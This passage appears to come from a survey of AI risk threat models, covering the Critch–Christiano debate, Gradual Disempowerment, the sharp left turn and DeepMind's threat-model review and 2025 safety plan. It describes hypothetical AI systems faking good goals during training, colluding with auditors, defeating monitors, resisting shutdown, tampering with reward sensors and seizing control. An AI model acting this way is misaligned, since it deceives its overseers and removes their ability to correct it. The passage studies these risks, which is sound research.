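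Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, or takes people's property and refuses to return it. Critch's answer explains the drift better than it explains the ending. Directors who cancel meetings to stay competitive still want to breathe, and an AI trying to do what they wanted would take that into account.

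They also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree and considered it unsafe to treat numbers close to 1 as if they were 1. One to the power of a million is 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That would be humanity's chance of survival if AI systems made a million independent decisions, each with a 0.9999 chance of being safe, and one unsafe decision were enough to cause a catastrophe. If the decisions all came from copies of one system and were safe or unsafe together, the chance would still be 0.9999. People may also catch mistakes before they add up. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of alignment, but he did not think the systems in the story were anywhere near the borderline.

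Christiano thought companies gain only a tiny advantage from neglecting people. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average savings rate is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Taxes usually transfer far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

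Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run but thought the early advantage could be decisive. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Inside one, a subculture that cares only about efficiency grows too subtly to alarm the leaders. It makes its host culture richer, and the rival has to copy it. Critch expected the two subcultures to work together easily because production is such a simple goal. Christiano couldn't see why they would, since an American widget maker that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch replied that automated companies could still make deals that benefited both sides, but they did not settle the point.

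Carl Shulman expected governments to step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for over $40 trillion of the roughly $130 trillion world economy, and China for over $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for far less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. Shulman argued that leaders with honest AI advisers would know what was coming and were few enough to reach a deal. Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he did not see how competing company boards could wreck it without an extreme failure of alignment.

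Kosoy went further and suggested that people could leave cooperation to their AIs. If each AI is aligned with its own user, the users can ask their AIs to design cooperative successors. Even an uncooperative AI has a reason to make itself cooperative if it thinks others might do the same. Kosoy wanted more research on this, but she found it plausible that solving alignment would be enough. Critch expected companies to deploy AI as soon as it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage. He thought that, by default, this would take less reliability than helping to preserve humanity.

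Critch and Christiano disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch thought technology companies would work hard on alignment anyway, so another researcher could do more good by studying cooperation. He did not want Christiano to change fields. Christiano thought alignment research was the easiest way to make progress, and he doubted that most of the technical work Critch recommended would help much.

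### Christiano's companion story

One commenter thought the real disagreement was whether people could manage slightly misaligned AI through constant vigilance. Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story", posted on 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, describes a society that tries this. Christiano had written it months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. He thought the story made alignment somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected.

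AI systems in the story run factories, investments and military procurement so quickly that people can judge them only by results. Early failures include a financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings it never made. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from it still look good.

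People fix each of these problems. They penalize fraud even if they discover it much later, add cameras, and audit the auditors. The fixes work, and people are healthier and richer. Some are frightened, but a country that stopped on its own would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually AI systems design and run the monitoring too, and nobody understands it. People can always train AI watchdogs to produce either frightening warnings or reassurance, so the warnings become meaningless. In the end, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centers, and fill the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

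Much of Christiano's story resembles the Production Web and Part I of his 2019 post. But he insisted that every machine in it is misaligned, because each one looks for plans that humans will later judge to be good, whether or not they are. None of them is trying to help people and failing because of how the machines interact.

Shah compared Critch's story with Christiano's in his *Alignment Newsletter* and found them similar and both plausible. Critch presents the disaster more as a failure of coordination, while Christiano presents it as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought each story needed both failures, so largely fixing either one would make both stories implausible. His best guess was that technical researchers would have more impact working on intent alignment, but he thought a person's interest in the topic mattered more. Critch strongly agreed with that last point.

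### "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025)

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues asked why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. They thought part of the answer was deliberate control, such as voting and boycotts, and a less visible part was that these institutions can't function without people. Workers earn about 60% of American national income because companies need their labor, and their spending then determines much of what companies produce. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. States that live on oil money need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Even the harm an ideology can do is limited, because it disappears if it destroys the communities that believe in it.

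All of these restraints weaken if AI can do the work, staff the army and spread ideas, even when no AI is seeking power. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

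Kulveit and colleagues cite the production web, which Critch had developed further with Stuart Russell, as a match for their own scenario. Like Critch, they believe that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough. But while Critch's process works by eliminating companies that are slow to automate, Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions treat people well partly because they need them, so a government that no longer needed its citizens could become less responsive even without a faster competitor. They also quote a 2024 post in which Critch, by then more worried, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result.

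Kulveit and colleagues' paper is built around six claims and has no plot. One LessWrong commenter asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AI in control rather than a few shareholders or dictators. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. He expects fear of AI to provoke movements and conflicts well before people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could stop protests before they have any effect. This is a reason to expect late protests to fail, but the argument is weaker for early protests, because the government would still need its citizens.

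The main reply, which Tom Davidson makes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that disempowerment of this kind requires either misaligned AI or a small group of humans who keep the power. He argues that people may stop earning wages, but some of them will still own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn money, governments can tax it. Human customers will still decide which films and ideas succeed. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and if alignment works, they will have truthful advisers to warn them that they are about to lose everything. Davidson thought extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment was about ten times more likely than all humans losing power despite aligned AI.

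Kulveit had answered a similar objection by pointing out that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. Another defender of the paper imagined two teams of humans and AIs, where only the more powerful team will survive the week. Both teams ask their AIs for as much power as possible, but the second insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

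This result depends on what staying in charge involves. Approving every decision would slow a team down badly, but owning the proceeds would not. Davidson points out that he could let his AI make as much money as possible for him without supervising it. That works only if the AI hands over the money when he asks.

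## The DeepMind team's sharp left turn posts and its review of threat models (2022)

Christiano and Critch described catastrophes that mostly take years and involve many AI systems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, thought one system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *A central AI alignment problem*, posted in June 2022, he predicted that some team would build an AI whose skills carry over to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it could threaten the whole world more or less alone. At the same moment, its good behavior would prove shallow and fail. Soares called this the sharp left turn. Later that year, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on DeepMind's alignment team tried to clarify his claim. The team also reviewed ten threat models, including his, in a common format.

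### Soares's argument

Soares relied heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, but it did so through hunger and sexual desire rather than an interest in descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. They also reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Their abilities had carried over to new problems, but their "alignment" with evolution had not.

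He expected the same of AI because a system can learn to think accurately and make plans from many different tasks. Training on almost any of them pulls it toward general competence, which he compared to sliding into a well. He thought nothing similar pulls its goals toward what people want. In his example, a company trains an AI to accept shutdown in video games and to answer moral questions correctly, and concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable and works out that shutdown would interfere with whatever it is pursuing.

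Richard Ngo replied that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the analogy between the two can't show which methods will fail. He also asked why an AI would learn to pursue goals coherently as early as it learned to do science, even if both skills have the same underlying structure. He compared this to mass and energy, which are equivalent, though the industrial revolution gave people enormous amounts of energy without letting them manufacture matter from it.

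### Three claims and two optional ones

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the prediction into three main claims:

1. An AI system's capabilities generalize far, to domains for which nobody optimized it.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition.
3. Humans can't intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but can't make enough progress on alignment.

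The threat model needs all three claims. Nobody will train an AI specifically to disempower humanity, so a system that can do it must have learned how from other tasks. If the old alignment techniques still worked, they would restrain the new system. If people could intervene, they could stop or repair it.

Two further claims are that capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time, and that they do so in an abrupt jump. Both would raise the risk by leaving people less warning, but the argument doesn't depend on them, so the left turn doesn't have to be sharp.

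### How capabilities might take off

One proposed mechanism is learning outside the training process. Humans improved slowly while they depended on genetic evolution, and much faster once they could learn during their lifetimes and pass on what they knew. An AI might similarly improve itself faster than training improves it, for example by writing documents to read later or by searching for prompts that make it work better. Training might also replace the AI's many specialized tricks with one general method of learning.

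Memory could have the same effect. A system with permanent notes accumulates knowledge until it reaches a critical point, and alignment methods that developers tested before that point stop working after it. Withholding memory might not help, because a system's outputs change the world and some of those changes come back as inputs. The system might also come across an explanation of a better way to reason, and then do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's.

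The other mechanism is a way steady progress could produce a sudden jump. Suppose a system is improving at many skills but lacks one that it needs to use the rest well. When it acquires that skill, all the others become more effective at once. Krakovna and colleagues' main example is situational awareness, the system's understanding of its place in the world and of how people train and deploy it. With that understanding, a system that already knows a lot about computer security and human psychology could use both in plans about its own situation.

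They compared this to few-shot prompting, in which a few examples in a prompt bring out an ability that a language model already had. No further training takes place, so an alignment technique that works by adjusting the model during training can't be applied at that point.

### Getting a model through the turn

In part 2, the team considered how people might manage such a transition. Its most promising plan was to find a model with good goals beforehand and rely on the model to preserve them. This would reduce the damage if alignment techniques failed midway, because the model itself would do much of the work of preserving its goals.

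The order in which the model learns things matters because a model that becomes aware of its situation while it has bad goals has a reason to fake good ones. Developers would restart the search if they found situational awareness without goals, signs of bad goals or deception, or an approaching jump in capabilities before the goals were right. Once they found good goals without situational awareness, they would train the awareness. The team saw several ways this could fail. Deceptive models might vastly outnumber good ones, and tools for reading a network's internal workings could not yet identify anything as complex as a goal.

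The model must then foresee what could change its goals. The team thought it might be able to do this before it became a good general planner, just as many people who plan badly can still tell that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. But if all capabilities generalize at once, the model can't reflect on its goals until the turn is already under way, and the plan fails. The threat model doesn't require all capabilities to generalize at once.

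A commenter objected that the model might keep its goals perfectly and still become dangerous, because doing what people wanted was never the best way to achieve those goals. Krakovna counted this as part of preserving goals and agreed it was a serious difficulty. She expected a model that really wanted to be helpful to ask for feedback when its understanding of the world changed. Another commenter concluded that if good goals must come first, people have to do most of the alignment work long before any sharp left turn, and the concept has little bearing on what they should do.

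### Disputes about the mechanism

*Sharp Left Turn*, a review on LessWrong, complained that many people in the field had read Soares's post but missed the part about why alignment breaks. According to the review, a network at first contains a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goal. Training rewards performance, and a more coherent agent performs better, so training pushes the network toward becoming one. That agent stores its goal differently, and nothing in the training preserves the old goal.

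This account gives a mechanism for the second claim, which part 1 had left for later. The reviewer admitted that they had not worked on the problem and did not understand it well, and cited no experiment in which a network's goals changed in this way.

Byrnes reviewed the wider debate in 2025 in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. Soares's side holds that capabilities generalize further than alignment because an AI gets feedback from reality on false beliefs and bad plans but not on bad goals. The other side, which includes the researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, holds that alignment generalizes further because it is easier to know what you want than how to get it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he doesn't want to make one. Pope also argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on so much knowledge, and that language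 models won't make a similar leap because they already learn from human culture.

Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out half of the process. People also judge which ideas make sense, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. With basically the same brains as 100,000 years ago, they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without any outside intelligence giving them better training. AI models, by contrast, had mostly improved because people kept building better ones. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the point when AI can do all of this for itself, indefinitely and in any field. He wrote that publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree.

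He also replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who gives early humans sensible drives, leaves, and returns to find ice cream, contraceptives and video games. He argues that new options can lead to behavior the designer didn't intend, even if the drives never change. Unlike Ev, AI developers can supervise, so Byrnes thinks the optimists are right as long as humans take part in nearly every step, but he doubts that this will last. He expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and expects people to waste that time.

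### Does a smooth trend rule out a sharp turn?

The claim of an abrupt jump is the easiest to compare with data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

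The rate seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two. The trend has steepened, though. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. But faster improvement is not the same as a sudden leap, and the record on these tasks so far is evidence against a leap.

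It is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can reflect uneven progress, and a jump can come from a small improvement.

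The trend also mainly covers tasks with checkable answers. METR tried some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Byrnes expects the ability to judge well when answers can't be checked to matter most. If lacking that ability is what limits AI, steady progress on software is weak evidence of what will happen when AI acquires it.

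Even smooth progress would not refute the three main claims. An AI could get slightly better at recognizing a test every month and eventually become good enough to defeat it. And a doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year, which may be too fast for people to solve the problem after they notice it. Soares wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't name the thresholds and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them, so it is hard to say how much METR's results should count against his view.

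### The literature review

Krakovna collected the team's work in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). It includes the *Threat Model Literature Review* of 1 November 2022, the genre's most explicit attempt to set a standard for judging threat models. Each of the review's ten entries has a summary and lists of strengths and weaknesses. The team judged the models by how well they would help researchers think of alignment projects and choose between them, and warned readers not to treat these verdicts as overall assessments.

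The first entry is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith argues that people will probably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks. If such a system has a faulty objective, it will tend to seek power, like the utility maximizers in Shah's talk. He breaks the argument into six claims, estimates the probability of each given those before it, and multiplies these to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He gives the first claim 65%, so the chance that the other five hold if the first does is about 8%.

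The team liked the breakdown because it shows people exactly where they disagree. But the team thought multiplying the probabilities might make the overall estimate too low, since people rarely put any claim close to 100%. Six claims at 90% each, for example, come to only 53%. Its other main complaint was that the report lacks a development model, which makes it hard to derive research questions from the report.

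Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* did better on this point, because its influence-seekers could plausibly come from scaling up existing methods. The team also found it plausible that they would arise by default. But it doubted the ending. Like Ngo, it thought the failing systems were described too vaguely, and it asked why governments wouldn't keep military decisions in human hands. It added that Christiano shows why a deceptive strategy would score well in training, but not why training would produce it.

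Cotra's post on AI takeover is the most detailed of the three. Cotra assumes that companies race, that training on diverse tasks with human feedback is enough to produce very powerful AI, and that companies take only obvious precautions. One company trains a model called Alex, which learns to plan creatively, that it is in training, and that it scores higher by looking safe than by always being safe. Copies of Alex later automate scientific research, human control weakens, and seizing power becomes Alex's best option.

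The team praised Cotra for stating her assumptions clearly and showing how deception could develop. It thought her case was strong if one accepts those assumptions, which it called pessimistic but not implausible. But it found the post long and hard to follow, and it thought some details were unnecessary, since a company could release Alex in stages, for example, and any training method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat.

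Carlsmith thus lost points for saying too little about how developers build the AI, and Cotra for saying more than her argument needed. These verdicts are compatible if the purpose is to choose research, because then a detail matters only if changing it would change what researchers should do. Soares scored well on relevance because he reminds researchers that their methods must still work on much more capable systems, but badly on argument because he relied so much on the analogy with evolution.

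### Sorting the models

The team sorted the ten models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The causes are specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The paths are misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of multiple systems.

- **Both causes, leading to power-seeking:** Carlsmith, Christiano's Part II, Cotra, Ngo, and a model by Shah that the review published for the first time.
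- **Goal misgeneralization, leading to power-seeking:** Soares, and Evan Hubinger's argument that training favors deceptive models. Hubinger compares such a model to Blaise Pascal, behaving well only to avoid hell.
- **Specification gaming, leading to power-seeking:** Michael Cohen and colleagues, whose AI learns that its reward depends on a thermometer rather than on the temperature of the room, and tampers with the thermometer.
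- **Specification gaming, leading to harmful interaction:** Critch, and Part I of Christiano's post.

The last group fits its threat models badly. Critch's failed bargain between company boards isn't specification gaming, and Christiano had already tied Part I to power-seeking. The team knew Christiano's comments suggested this, but analyzed a version without power-seeking because that version differed most from the other models and was the one many readers had in mind. It also admitted that Soares's model might involve specification gaming. The sorting is therefore more useful for showing the possible arguments than for recording what each author believed.

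In a companion post, the team set out a threat model that all its members found plausible. In this model, AGI comes from scaling up current deep learning and fine-tuning it with human feedback, without many fundamental new ideas. The resulting system plans toward its own goals and seeks power, mostly because of goal misgeneralization. It hides its aims by behaving well, researchers can't read its reasoning well enough to catch it, and decision-makers respond poorly to warnings. The team concluded that alignment researchers might agree more than their arguments suggest.

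When Krakovna later reviewed part 1 of the sharp left turn posts, she still endorsed its list of claims but called the sharp left turn a special case of this consensus model. Like the sharp left turn, the consensus model requires that capabilities generalize far and that people fail to intervene, but it doesn't require the generalization to be simultaneous or abrupt. It also doesn't require alignment techniques to be fundamentally unsuited to more capable systems, as long as they fail to detect the deception. Evidence of smooth progress therefore counts less against the consensus model than against Soares's.

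### DeepMind's approach in 2025

Krakovna and Varma also contributed to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans. They still expected AGI to come from the current kind of machine learning, and they still considered goal misgeneralization a major obstacle to showing that a system is safe. But they no longer sorted risks by technical cause. They sorted them by who, if anyone, intends harm, so as to group risks that call for similar remedies. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes and structural risks have no adversary.

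Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented by changing just one of them. They include most of what worried Critch. The authors left them out of their plans because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply.

They also rejected the abrupt version of the sharp left turn as a basis for planning. They assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps while computing power and research effort increase gradually. Developers can then test their methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few. They accepted that progress might become extremely fast if AI automates research, so their assumption limits the size of each step but not the time between steps. It also concerns only capabilities,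 so if Soares is right that good behavior in weaker systems is shallow, each generation could pass its tests until one was capable enough to get around them.

The authors propose a second line of defense against this danger, in case training fails to produce an aligned model. Borrowing from computer security, they would have developers treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limit what it can access and monitor what it does.
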